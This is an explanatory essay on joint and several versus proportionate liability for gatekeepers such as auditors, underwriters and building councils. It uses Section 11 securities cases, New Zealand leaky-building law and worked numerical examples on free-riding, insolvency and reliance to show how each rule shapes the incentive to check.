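# Joint and Several versus Proportionate Liability for Gatekeepers Who Share Responsibility

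## Gatekeepers and the two ways of sharing liability

A gatekeeper is a professional or firm, such as an auditor, underwriter, lawyer or building inspector, whose check or approval can stop someone else's wrongdoing or error before it does harm. A large transaction usually involves several gatekeepers. When they all miss the same problem, a court has to decide how much of the victim's loss each one pays. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. Under proportionate liability, also called several or non-joint liability, each party pays only the share that the court assigns to it. The choice between these rules determines who bears the loss. It may also affect how carefully each gatekeeper works, since a firm that expects others to check or pay has less reason to check for itself. Most of the debate has concerned auditors and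 the building trade, but the same problem arises for AI systems that are reviewed by developers, outside evaluators and deployers.

### Why the law reaches past the wrongdoer

Suppose a company sells its shares to the public for the first time. In the United States it files a registration statement, a document that describes the business and includes its accounts. An auditor examines the accounts and gives an opinion on them. An underwriter, usually an investment bank, markets the shares to investors, and lawyers draft the documents. Now suppose the company has invented much of its revenue. The company is the primary wrongdoer, the party whose conduct the others were supposed to check. The others invented nothing, but the company needed their services to sell the shares, and any of them could have refused.

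In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He asked when the law should impose it on people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of the misconduct.

Gatekeepers are held liable partly because suing the wrongdoer often does too little. If a company's assets are worth less than the harm it causes, the threat of a judgment deters it only weakly. Its managers may also be lying to keep their jobs in a business close to bankruptcy. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reports Jennifer Arlen and William Carney's argument that making the company pay may have little effect on such managers. An auditor with its own assets and other clients to keep is easier to influence.

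For Kraakman, this depends largely on the gatekeeper's assets and expertise compared with the wrongdoer's and, in cases of deliberate fraud, also on how easily the wrongdoer can go around an honest gatekeeper. Holding one auditor liable achieves little if a company it turns away can hire a laxer auditor the following week.

Others are more doubtful. Andrew Tuch, in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the direct liability of companies and individuals deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives would, which he thinks is very hard to establish. Gatekeepers depend on the clients they monitor for their fees, and they may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing fraud. When several gatekeepers work on one deal, gaps and overlaps between their checks can weaken the whole arrangement, a problem Tuch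 addresses in a separate theory of interdependent gatekeepers.

The legal threat to gatekeepers may also be weaker in practice than in law. Strauss (2025), in *IPO Gatekeeper Liability*, examined more than 3,800 initial public offerings in the United States from 1997 to 2019 and found that underwriters and auditors very rarely paid settlements, even in offerings that showed signs of inadequate gatekeeping.

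### Fault, shares and contribution

There are two standards for whether a party is liable at all. Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm no matter how much care it took. Under a negligence rule, it is liable only if it took less than due care, the level of care the law requires.

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 uses something close to each of them for a single offering. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, investors who bought shares on a materially false registration statement may sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the document, the underwriters, and the accountants who certified part of it. The list does not include lawyers as such, so it does not cover a lawyer who only drafts the document. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful, but the others can, usually by proving that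 they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statements were true. They are held to the standard of "a prudent man in the management of his own property".

Investors have tried to hold auditors to a stricter standard. In *Hunt v. PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Section 11 claims against Bloom Energy's auditor, which had given an audit opinion for the company's public offering. According to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, the court held that Section 11 does not make accountants strictly liable for a client's financial statements and that an audit opinion does not guarantee that those statements are free from error. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision on May 18, 2026.

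Under a negligence rule, a gatekeeper is liable for its own wrong, failing to check properly, although people often describe gatekeepers as liable for wrongs they did not commit. That failure is expensive because of what the primary wrongdoer did.

A gatekeeper must also have contributed to the particular loss it pays for. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Liability of Multiple Defendants* (2014) gives the example of a leaky house that costs $250,000 to repair. The architect, the builder and the council that approved the work all negligently contributed to all of the damage, while a subcontractor who badly waterproofed one deck contributed to only $75,000 of it. Under joint and several liability, each of the first three can be liable for the full $250,000, and the subcontractor for $75,000. The rule applies only where several parties have caused the same loss and a court has no sensible way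 to split it into separate injuries.

The liable parties can still divide the damages among themselves. Apportionment assigns each party a percentage share of responsibility. Contribution is the right of a party that paid more than its share to recover the excess from the others. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) note in *Joint Tortfeasors* that legal systems usually set contribution shares equally or according to fault, and that without a right of contribution, the loss stays with whichever party the victim chose to pursue.

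### Who pays a loss of 100

Suppose that investors lose 100 on the fraudulent offering. A court finds the company 70% responsible, its auditor 20% and the underwriter 10%.

If all three can pay, the rules differ only in procedure. Under proportionate liability, the investors collect 70 from the company, 20 from the auditor and 10 from the underwriter. Under joint and several liability, they may collect the full 100 from the auditor, which must then recover 70 from the company and 10 from the underwriter. The auditor ends up paying 20 under either rule.

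Now suppose the company is bankrupt and pays nothing. Its 70 becomes an uncollectible share, the part of a judgment assigned to a party that cannot pay it. Under proportionate liability, the investors bear that share. Joint and several liability shifts it to a gatekeeper. Under the ordinary contribution rules that the New Zealand Law Commission describes, the gatekeeper the investors pursue first bears it, because the other owes contribution only up to its own share.

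| Final burden | All can pay, either rule | Company bankrupt, joint and several, investors pursue auditor | Company bankrupt, joint and several, investors pursue underwriter | Company bankrupt, proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Auditor | 20 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Underwriter | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Investors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The auditor's liability can rise from 20 to 90 without any change in its conduct. The underwriter's can rise from 10 to 80, although Section 11 ordinarily caps an underwriter's exposure at the offering price of the shares it underwrote. The Commission thought it wrong that so much should depend on whom the victim happened to sue. It proposed a "supplementary contribution", which would spread the missing share among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault. In this example, the auditor would pay about 67 and the underwriter about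 33, and the investors would still recover their full loss.

The American Law Institute's *Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, a restatement of US law by a body of lawyers and judges, sets out five tracks. Besides the two pure rules, they include other compromises, such as joint and several liability with reallocation, and hybrids that depend on a defendant's percentage of responsibility or on the type of damages.

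### Where else the two rules part

Bankruptcy after judgment is the simplest case. The rules can also give different results when investors cannot sue one of the parties, or when one of them settles or wins at trial.

If the company went into liquidation before the investors sued, it may never appear in court. Lawyers call this the "empty chair" problem, and the New Zealand Law Commission found no good solution to it under proportionate liability. If the court counts the absent company's 70% share, the investors can collect only 30 from the auditor and underwriter, who have a strong incentive to blame the company because it isn't there to answer. If the court ignores the company and divides the whole 100 between the two gatekeepers, the result depends on when the company collapsed, and investors might gain by waiting for it to collapse before suing.

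When one defendant settles, the reduction in the claim against the others depends on the set-off rule. Suppose the company settles for 40. Under a pro tanto set-off, the claim falls by the amount paid, from 100 to 60. If the law also protects the company from contribution claims, as it does in some systems, the auditor and underwriter together face 60 under joint and several liability, twice their combined share of 30. Under an apportioned-share set-off, the claim falls by the company's 70%, leaving 30, and the investors bear the cost of settling for less than the company's share. Kornhauser and Revesz observe that courts sometimes hold "good faith" hearings on whether a settlement was adequate, to protect the defendants who did not settle.

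When defendants might win at trial, the value of a claim can depend on the liability rule even if they are all solvent. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two solvent defendants who are equally at fault. The victim has a 50% chance of winning against each, and the two outcomes are independent. Under proportionate liability, the victim expects to recover $50, a 50% chance of $50 from each defendant. Under joint and several liability, the victim recovers the full $100 by beating either defendant. The chance of that is 75%, so the claim is worth $75. If the victim will either win both cases or lose both, the claim is worth $50 under both rules.

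That extra value falls most heavily on defendants with a small share of the fault. When Kornhauser and Revesz change the split of fault to 25% and 75%, the party with the smaller share expects to pay $31.25 under joint and several liability, compared with $12.50 under proportionate liability. Most gatekeepers are in roughly this position, with a modest share of the blame and a client who is much more at fault. Kornhauser (2013) writes in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* that lawyers had not noticed the higher value of the claim before economists studied the rule, and that it affects how much care defendants take.

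Uncertainty at trial also qualifies the table above, which assumes that the investors have won against every defendant. They might instead win against the bankrupt company and lose against the auditor, in which case joint and several liability does nothing for them. For this reason, and because parties settle, Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that the victim and the solvent defendant generally divide a bankrupt defendant's share, and that in a broad range of cases the victim bears all of it. They reject the common view that the solvent defendant always absorbs the entire share.

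### Fairness and the incentive to check

The choice between the two rules remains contested. In New Zealand, after thousands of newly built homes turned out to leak, the local councils that had approved the building work were often the only defendants left with money. The New Zealand Law Commission still advised keeping joint and several liability, because parties who helped cause a loss should bear the risk of a missing defendant before an innocent victim does. According to the Commission, the government of the day accepted that advice.

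A later government has instead proposed proportionate liability for the building sector, and its bill passed its first reading in July 2026 (New Zealand Government, *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth*, 2026). To protect homeowners, the bill requires warranties for most new homes and insurance for designers and engineers. The minister, Chris Penk, said that councils had for too long paid for defects they did not cause. He is right about the other parties' shares, but a council sued for negligence pays nothing unless a court finds that its own carelessness contributed to the damage.

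The Commission remarked that opinions on fairness tend to depend on whether a person is more likely to be a plaintiff or a defendant. Incentives are easier to analyze and measure. Critics of joint and several liability told the Commission that fear of paying 100% of the damages leads firms to take excessive precautions, which raise costs and discourage new methods. The Commission was unconvinced because fear of any liability, or a vague standard of care, might have the same effect. It also looked for empirical evidence that proportionate liability was more efficient and found none.

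In 1995, the US Congress moved many defendants in securities fraud suits to proportionate liability, which gives researchers a change to study. The open question is which rule gives each gatekeeper more reason to do its own checking, and at what cost. An auditor facing a bill of 90 may not check harder than one facing a bill of 20. That depends on the standard of care, what the other gatekeepers do, and whether the auditor could pay 90.

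## How each rule changes the decision to check

A gatekeeper that cares only about money will check when the check costs less than the liability it saves. An invented example shows how the liability rule affects that saving. An auditor and an underwriter can each check a company's accounts once, at a cost of 6 per check. The expected harm to investors, meaning the possible loss multiplied by its probability, is 40 if neither checks, 20 if one does and 10 if both do. The firms decide without seeing each other's choice, and each wants to minimize its own total cost. For now, both can pay whatever they owe and nobody else is liable. The harm might come from an honest mistake in the accounts.

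| Who checks | Expected harm | Cost of checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| One | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Both | 10 | 12 | 22 |

Both should check, because the second check still prevents harm of 10 at a cost of 6.

### Strict liability and free-riding

Suppose both firms are strictly liable and split the harm equally. If the underwriter checks, the auditor pays 11 by checking (6 for the check and 5 for its half of the remaining harm) and 10 by skipping (half of 20), so it skips. If the underwriter does not check, the auditor pays 16 by checking and 20 by skipping, so it checks.

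As a result, exactly one of them checks. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice. A second check would prevent harm of 10, but half of that benefit would go to the other firm, and the auditor won't spend 6 to save itself 5. Checking less because others are expected to check is called free-riding.

The example does not determine which firm checks. Each would rather be the one that skips, since the firm that skips pays 10 and the firm that checks pays 16. If they cannot agree, they may choose unpredictably. There is also an equilibrium in which each firm checks 80% of the time, which leaves a 4% chance that neither does.

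When both firms can pay, joint and several liability changes none of this, because contribution restores the equal split. Kornhauser and Revesz reach the same conclusion in a model of two firms that dump waste at one landfill, where each extra unit of waste does more damage than the last. Each firm's extra waste raises the other firm's bill as well as its own, so both dump too much under either rule.

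The problem is general. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which everyone can see the joint output but nobody can see how hard each member worked. If the members' rewards always add up to exactly what the team produced, no way of dividing the output gives every member a reason to make the efficient effort.

Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. When output falls slightly, nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each of them. At the efficient level of effort, a member who slacks enough to reduce output by 1 saves about 1 in effort, so each member must lose about 1 when output falls by 1. With two members, the losses have to total about 2, but output has fallen by only 1.

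The same calculation applies to the auditor and underwriter. No split of the harm would make both of them check, because each would have to save more than 6 from the second check, for a total of more than 12, and that check prevents harm of only 10. If the auditor bore 70% of the harm and the underwriter 30%, the auditor would always check and the underwriter would skip the check.

### Why negligence works better

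Holmstrom's result holds only if nobody can see individual effort. A court applying a negligence rule, however, tries to find out who was careful, and it can excuse careful parties from liability.

In the example, suppose a gatekeeper is liable only if it failed to check, and only for harm above 10, the amount that would remain even if both firms checked. Under joint and several liability, an auditor that skips its check while the underwriter checks owes the whole increase in harm, from 10 to 20, so it will spend 6 on checking to avoid paying 10. If neither firm checks, they owe 30 together, or 15 each, and either could avoid its 15 by spending 6. Both firms therefore check.

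Proportionate liability can give a different result, depending on what happens to the careful firm's share. In Kornhauser and Revesz's version of the rule, even a careful firm has a share, because shares depend on how much waste each firm dumped. The victim cannot collect that share because the careful firm did nothing wrong. If the auditor and underwriter have equal shares, an auditor that skips the check when the underwriter does not pays only 5, and investors bear the other 5. The auditor therefore skips the check, and again only one of the two firms checks.

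This gap between the rules disappears if the court divides the loss by fault, because a careful underwriter's share is then zero and the auditor owes the full 10 under either rule. In this example, it also disappears if damages cover the whole harm of 20, because half of that is 10, which is still more than a check costs.

Both firms might instead be careless, each counting on the other to pay part of the bill. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, analyzed how different ways of dividing damages affect care, and their later survey explains why joint and several liability prevents this outcome. The argument assumes that both firms can pay and that the court sets the standard of care at the efficient level. If one firm is careful, the other must pay for all the harm its own carelessness adds. That is more than it saves by being careless, so it is careful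 too. If both are careless, together they must pay for all the added harm, which is more than their combined savings. However the court splits the bill, at least one of them would have done better by taking care.

In the example, two careless firms together save 12 by not checking and owe 30. At least one of them must owe 15 or more, and it would rather spend 6 on checking. The only equilibrium is for both firms to check.

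*Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) gives a short proof of the same point for accidents where care changes the probability of a fixed loss. The proof holds for any division of the damages between two careless parties, even without a right of contribution, in which case each party's expected share is the chance that the victim picks it to sue.

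These arguments require the careless parties together to pay for all the harm they added. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, proved that every equilibrium is efficient when this condition is met. They also showed that the usual legal test of causation, the "but-for" test, can prevent it from being met. Under that test, a careless party is liable only for the harm that would have been avoided if it alone had been careful.

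In one example, two firms can each pollute a river. If one pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth 1, and each firm must spend 49 to prevent its pollution. When both pollute, each firm can argue that 70 fish would have died anyway, so it owes only 30. Paying 30 is cheaper than spending 49, so both keep polluting. Both firms being careful is also an equilibrium, since a lone polluter would owe 70, but two firms that already pollute have no reason to switch to it.

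Gatekeepers could fall into this trap if their checks were useful mainly in combination. For example, a fraud might be discovered only when someone compares the auditor's record of sales with the lawyer's research into who owns the customers. If both did nothing, each could argue that its own work would have achieved little. The auditor and underwriter in the running example cannot argue this, because when neither checks, a check by either one would have prevented harm of 20. The two amounts add up to 40, more than the 30 of avoidable harm.

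Lando and Schweizer consider two broader tests that restore the incentive when the parties act simultaneously. The first counts a party as a cause if its carelessness was a necessary part of some group of careless acts sufficient to produce the injury. The American Law Institute's most recent restatement of tort law takes this approach. The second, the Shapley value, takes the harm a party's carelessness adds to each possible combination of careless parties and averages it. Each polluter's carelessness adds 70 in harm if the other is careful and 30 if the other is careless. The average is 50, just enough to make spending 49 on care worthwhile.

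### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

So far the two rules have differed little. They diverge when a primary wrongdoer bears most of the fault but has no money.

Suppose the company falsified its accounts and then went bankrupt. The court assigns the company 80% of the fault and the other 20% to whichever gatekeepers failed to check, split equally if both failed. Damages against the gatekeepers still cover only the harm above 10, and a check still costs 6. The table shows the amount an auditor expects to pay if it skips its check.

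| If the underwriter | Proportionate liability | Joint and several, company bankrupt | Joint and several, company can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| does not check | 3 | 15 | 3 |

Under proportionate liability, neither firm checks, because the auditor would spend 6 to save at most 3 and the underwriter is in the same position. Expected harm is 40, the worst outcome in the example. Under joint and several liability, careless gatekeepers must also cover the company's share. Skipping the check then costs a firm 10 or 15, so both firms check and expected harm falls to 10.

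The difference comes from how each rule treats the missing 80%. A gatekeeper that is careless on its own adds harm of 10, and under joint and several liability it pays exactly 10. It will therefore make any check that costs less than 10, which is also the most a second check is worth. Under proportionate liability, both firms will check only if checking costs less than 2, so switching to that rule would preserve cheap, routine checks but not expensive ones.

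A court could make proportionate liability work by assigning more fault to the gatekeepers. If a check costs 6, one firm would check when the gatekeepers' share is between 40% and 60%, and both would check when it is above 60%. If only one firm was careless, it would bear that whole share, and courts may be reluctant to put most of the blame for a fraud on a firm that failed to notice it. A small surcharge would not help much either. If investors could collect 50% more from a careless gatekeeper, as the 1995 US Act allows in some cases, the amounts of 2 and 3 would rise to 3 and 4.5, still less than the cost of a check.

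If the company can pay, contribution makes the two rules lead to the same payments, and an auditor that was the only careless gatekeeper ends up paying 2. That liability is too small to make either gatekeeper check under either rule. A solvent company will pay 80% of the harm, so it has its own reason to avoid it and may be willing to pay for checks that catch its managers' mistakes. *The Manager and the Auditor in a Double Moral Hazard Setting* (Feess and Nell, 1998) shows that an extra fee, payable only if the auditor finds a false statement, can restore efficient incentives for both the auditor and the manager, although professional codes of ethics prohibit such fees.

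Joint and several liability therefore improves gatekeeping most when the company is likely to be bankrupt by the time investors sue. Gatekeepers also face the largest bills in that situation, and they may not be able to pay them either.

### Gatekeepers with limited assets

A firm cannot lose more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a party with $30,000 in assets that may cause $100,000 in harm. The party will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000, so it may take too little care. In Shavell's model, the loss has a fixed size and care reduces only its probability. Under strict liability, a party with very few assets takes no care, and above that level of assets, care rises with assets.

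A negligence rule reduces this problem because taking due care removes liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. In the running example, the possible loss is 100, and its probability is 40% if neither firm checks, 20% if one does and 10% if both do. A check costs the auditor 6. Suppose the underwriter checks and the auditor would have to cover any damages alone. Under negligence, an auditor that skips the check has a 20% chance of losing its assets, so it will check if its assets exceed 30. Under strict liability, checking only reduces that chance from 20% to 10%, so it will check only if its assets exceed 60. Both thresholds are below 100, so the auditor may check even if it could not pay for the whole loss.

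Insurance increases the amount a gatekeeper can pay, but Shavell explains that it may weaken the incentive to take care. An insurer can charge careless clients more if it can observe how carefully they work. Otherwise, insured clients have less to lose from a failure. Firms with few assets also have little reason to buy full insurance, because part of the premium would pay for losses they could never have paid themselves.

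In *Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors* (1990), Kornhauser and Revesz studied how one party's lack of assets affects the care taken by another. They returned to the landfill and gave one of the firms no assets at all. This firm has nothing to lose, so it dumps as much waste as it finds profitable. The question is how the other firm responds, and in their analysis of strict liability the answer depends on its assets:

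- If its assets are low, it behaves as if it had none and dumps as much as possible under both rules.
- If its assets are in a middle range, it dumps as much as possible under joint and several liability but restrains itself under proportionate liability.
- If its assets are high, it restrains itself under both rules, and does so more under joint and several liability.

When assets are high, joint and several liability is better because the solvent firm takes account of all the damage, including the extra damage its own waste adds to the other firm's. It therefore dumps less than it would if the other firm were careful, which is the right response because the other firm won't be careful.

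Kornhauser and Revesz call the result for the middle range a "domino" effect. Joint and several liability makes the solvent firm pay the bankrupt firm's share as well as its own. If the total is more than the solvent firm can comfortably pay, it may stop trying to remain solvent. Once its liability exceeds its assets, additional damage costs it nothing, so it behaves like the bankrupt firm. Under proportionate liability, it owes less, so it still benefits from taking care to stay solvent.

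For this reason they conclude that neither rule is always better at deterring harm, and they report the same conclusion under negligence. They also note an exception, from work by Watts, that the domino effect disappears if each party's chance of insolvency is independent of the other's.

### Whether checking changes the size of a loss or its probability

The domino effect may matter less for gatekeepers than for polluters. A firm that dumps less waste reduces the eventual damage, so it can choose whether to keep its liability within what it can pay. A gatekeeper's check often reduces the chance of a loss rather than its size.

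Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, studied how much care a single party takes when it may be unable to pay damages. When care changes only the probability of a loss, as when a pilot flies more carefully, the party takes too little care, and the fewer assets it has, the less care it takes. When care changes only the size of a loss, the party takes the right amount of care if it has enough assets to make staying solvent worthwhile, and no care otherwise. They place Kornhauser and Revesz's study of insolvency among the models in which care changes the size of the loss.

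This comparison of the two cases uses the same numbers as before. Suppose the underwriter has no assets and never checks. The auditor is strictly liable, and each firm has half of the responsibility. A check by the auditor costs 6 and reduces expected harm from 40 to 20. In one case, a loss is certain and the check reduces its size from 40 to 20. In the other, any loss is 100 and the check reduces its probability from 40% to 20%. Paying for the check does not reduce the assets available to pay damages.

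| Auditor's assets | Check changes size, joint and several | Check changes size, proportionate | Check changes probability, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16 | Skips | Skips | Skips |
| 16 to 26 | Skips | Checks | Skips |
| 26 to 30 | Checks | Checks | Skips |
| Above 30 | Checks | Checks | Checks |

An auditor with assets of 22 shows how the domino effect works. Checking costs 6 and reduces the loss from 40 to 20. Under joint and several liability, the auditor is responsible for the whole loss. If it skips the check, it owes 40 but loses only its 22. If it checks, it pays 20 in damages plus the cost of the check, or 26 in total, so skipping is cheaper. Under proportionate liability, the auditor owes half the loss. It pays 20 if it skips the check and 16 if it checks, so checking is cheaper.

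When a check changes only the probability of a loss, and the other parties' behavior stays the same, the auditor's incentive to check is at least as strong under joint and several liability as under proportionate liability, whatever its assets. If a loss occurs, the auditor pays either what it owes or all its assets, whichever is less. It owes at least as much under joint and several liability, so it also pays at least as much. A check reduces the chance of having to make that payment by the same amount under both rules.

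The choice of rule can matter much more when the auditor's share of responsibility is small. In the version above, the auditor's half of the loss is 50, which is enough to make it check if it has enough assets. If its share were only 20%, it would owe 20 under proportionate liability. Checking would halve its 40% chance of paying, which would reduce its expected payment by only 4, so it would never check, however wealthy it was. Under joint and several liability, it would still check with any assets above 30.

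Joint and several liability strengthens each firm's incentive to check if the other firms' behavior stays fixed, but it does not guarantee that every firm checks more once they have all adjusted. A check is worth less when someone else is also checking, because it reduces the probability of the loss from 20% to 10% instead of from 40% to 20%. If the rule leads a wealthy auditor to start checking, a strictly liable underwriter with little money might decide to stop.

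Whether a gatekeeper's checks reduce the probability of a loss or its size depends on the job. An underwriter that refuses to go ahead with a fraudulent offering may prevent the sale and all the losses that would follow, which is close to a change in probability. An auditor that reviews the same company every year may catch a fraud while it is still small, which reduces the size of the loss as well. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest also consider care that reduces both at once. In that case, a party with enough assets still takes the right amount of care, while one with fewer assets takes too little. Some form of the domino effect could therefore still occur among gatekeepers whose checks limit the damage, particularly small firms facing losses far beyond their means.

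Limited assets can also lead a party to take too much care of one kind. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest describe a shipowner who can buy navigation equipment to prevent a wreck and lifeboats to limit the harm if one happens. An owner who would be bankrupted by a wreck anyway may buy no lifeboats and spend too much on navigation. Their later paper, *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (2006), identifies another possible cause. Money spent on precautions may reduce what is left to pay damages later, which makes precautions cheaper for a party that expects to go bankrupt.

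### Charging each party for all the harm it adds

Sharing a single loss weakens incentives because the shares add up to no more than the loss. One remedy is to let total payments exceed the loss. Holmstrom assigned this role to someone outside the team, who can run a reward scheme that does not pay out exactly what the team produces. In Border's simple version, every member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. If one member slacks, everyone loses their bonus, and none of them receives the withheld money. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally work when the members are risk-averse.

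Miceli and Segerson's *Joint liability in torts* (1991) applied a similar idea to accidents. According to Kornhauser and Revesz's survey, the paper's rule makes each party responsible for the marginal damage it causes, meaning the damage its own conduct adds given what the others did. This leads to efficient decisions about both how much care to take and whether to engage in the activity.

In the running example, an auditor that skips its check while the underwriter checks would pay 10, the harm its failure added, and would therefore check. If both skipped, each would pay 20, because a check by either would have reduced the harm from 40 to 20. Together they would pay 40 for avoidable harm of 30. The excess gives each of them a full incentive, but ordinary tort law does not let a victim recover more than the loss. This rule also requires the court to work out what would have happened if each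 party had acted differently.

*Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (Cooter and Porat, 2005) proposes a rule for cases where a court can measure the total harm but not each party's contribution. The rule holds every party liable for all the harm above the efficient level, whoever caused it. In one example, five factories discharge 600 units of pollution into a river where the efficient total is 500. Each factory would owe damages for all 100 excess units. Because any reduction a factory makes lowers its own damages by the full value of that reduction, the factories cut pollution to 500 and owe no damages.

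The rule would charge the auditor and the underwriter each for all the expected harm above 10. If the underwriter checks, checking costs the auditor 6 and skipping costs it 10. If the underwriter does not check, checking costs the auditor 16 and skipping costs it 30. The auditor therefore checks in either case, and so does the underwriter. The court does not have to determine who was careful.

Cooter and Porat limit their proposal to cases where total harm can be verified, the efficient level can be calculated and there are not too many parties. Gatekeepers are few, but the other conditions are harder to meet. An agency can measure pollution in a river, but after an offering a court sees either a large loss or none, and it cannot tell from one large loss whether the expected harm was 10 or 20. The rule would also make a careful underwriter pay for an auditor's failure, which is hard to reconcile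 with a system that holds gatekeepers liable only for their own negligence.

Their proposal also avoids a problem they found in earlier schemes, including Miceli and Segerson's, that subsidize polluters who together do better than the target. These schemes reward every polluter in the group for the same improvement, so the group can profit by cutting pollution further than is worthwhile.

### The cost of too much liability

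If courts never made mistakes, joint and several liability would cost careful gatekeepers nothing under a negligence rule. They would check, avoid liability and charge a fee that covered the cost of the check. Complaints about excessive liability make more sense when a careful firm may still lose in court.

Suppose again that the possible loss is 100 and that it happens 10% of the time even when both firms check. In a quarter of those cases, the court wrongly decides that the auditor skipped its check. The court concludes that this doubled the risk, so it attributes half of the loss, 50, to the auditor's carelessness. The company is bankrupt and bears 80% of the fault, so the auditor pays 50 under joint and several liability and 10 under proportionate liability. The risk of a mistaken judgment therefore costs the auditor an expected 1.25 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second.

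If the auditor could rule out such mistakes by spending 1 on extra paperwork, it would do so only under joint and several liability. The paperwork would protect the auditor but not investors. If nothing could rule the mistakes out, the auditor would have to add their expected cost to its fee. For a client four times as likely to fail despite both checks, it would add 5 under joint and several liability, almost as much as the check itself costs. Some sound but risky companies might be unable to pay the extra amount, and gatekeepers might turn them away.

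Golding's analysis suggests that courts can partly correct for this. If the parties are as uncertain as the court about how their care will appear at trial, and the court's errors are not too large, the court can usually adjust the standard of care so that they choose the right level under any sharing rule. If the parties know more than the court, rules with contribution can do better than rules without it, because the court can also adjust the parties' shares of liability.

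Kornhauser and Revesz's finding that claims are often worth more under joint and several liability raises a similar issue. They distinguish two reasons why a victim might have only a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant is at fault but this is hard to prove, the extra value brings its expected liability closer to the harm it caused. If it is truly uncertain whether the defendant is liable, the extra value pushes its expected liability above that harm. They treat this as a matter of fairness, but it also affects incentives, because a gatekeeper that expects to pay for more harm than it causes will work too cautiously or avoid the client.

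Turning a client away is not always a loss to society. Even when both firms check, expected harm of 10 remains. Under a negligence rule, investors bear that harm if the company is bankrupt, and nobody who decided to go ahead with the offering has to pay. Shavell points out that parties who take due care under a negligence rule may still engage in too much risky activity, because they do not pay for the harm that remains. Strict liability would add that 10 to the gatekeepers' fees and discourage offerings worth less than the harm they are expected to do. But higher fees also discourage good companies if the fees reflect mistaken judgments instead of real risk.

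The law can also cause waste by requiring too many checks. Suppose the second check reduced expected harm only from 20 to 16. It would not be worth its cost of 6, so one check would be enough. If a court still treated any failure to check as negligent and awarded the whole loss, the only gatekeeper that failed to check would expect to pay 20 under joint and several liability. Both firms would therefore check, and the second check would waste 2. With a 20% share under proportionate liability, that gatekeeper would expect to pay only 4 and would skip the wasteful check. But if neither firm checked, each would also expect to pay 4, so neither would make the one check that was worth making. To get exactly one check, the law needs a rule for when a gatekeeper may leave checking to another.

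## When one gatekeeper may rely on another's work

A court assigns percentage shares only to parties it has already found liable. Under a negligence rule, a gatekeeper that was entitled to rely on someone else's check has taken due care, so it pays nothing under either joint and several or proportionate liability. Lawyers call this argument a reliance defense. If the defense fails, the gatekeeper counts as careless and may owe anything from a small share to the whole loss.

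Such rules can prevent wasted work. Suppose again that only one of the two checks is worth making, and that the law lets the underwriter rely on the auditor. The underwriter skips its check, and the auditor knows it would be the only gatekeeper at fault if it skipped its own. If the company is bankrupt and damages cover the whole loss, an auditor that skipped would expect to pay 40 under joint and several liability, or 8 under proportionate liability with 20% of the fault. Both amounts are more than the 6 that a check costs, so the auditor checks under either rule. If the underwriter also had a duty to check, two careless firms would split the 8 under proportionate liability, and neither would check.

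Letting one gatekeeper rely on another's work is harmful when a second check is valuable. In the original example, where both firms should check, leaving all the checking to the auditor raises the total cost from 22 to 26. The value of a second check depends largely on whether the two gatekeepers are examining the same thing.

### Overlapping checks and separate checks

In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch (2010) argued that earlier theory had overlooked this question. That theory assumed either that each transaction had only one gatekeeper or that each of several gatekeepers could stop a fraud alone. In practice, companies divide the work among lawyers, investment banks and accountants, and the ability of each to deter fraud may depend on the others.

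Two hypothetical gatekeepers might both examine the same accounts, each might examine a different half of the business, or the fraud might become visible only when they compare their findings.

| Expected harm | Neither checks | One checks | Both check | Harm the second check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same accounts | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Different halves | 40 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Findings must be compared | 40 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

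When two gatekeepers are responsible for the same material, one that relies on the other loses some protection, but the other has at least examined that material. When each is responsible for a different half, one firm's work provides no assurance about the other half, however careful it was, and each firm may believe the other has covered something that neither has examined. When a problem can be found only by combining what both firms know, a single check achieves nothing, and even two careful checks fail if the firms never talk to each other.

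Tuch compares gatekeepers who share responsibility to joint tortfeasors, people whose separate wrongs combine to cause one injury. Joint and several liability may make a careless gatekeeper pay for what other gatekeepers missed. But a gatekeeper that did its own part carefully owes nothing under either joint and several or proportionate liability, unless its duty of care included sharing what it found and it failed to do so. Tuch also identifies gaps in US securities law that arise because gatekeeping is split among firms, and suggests reforms to compel gatekeepers to cooperate in filling them.

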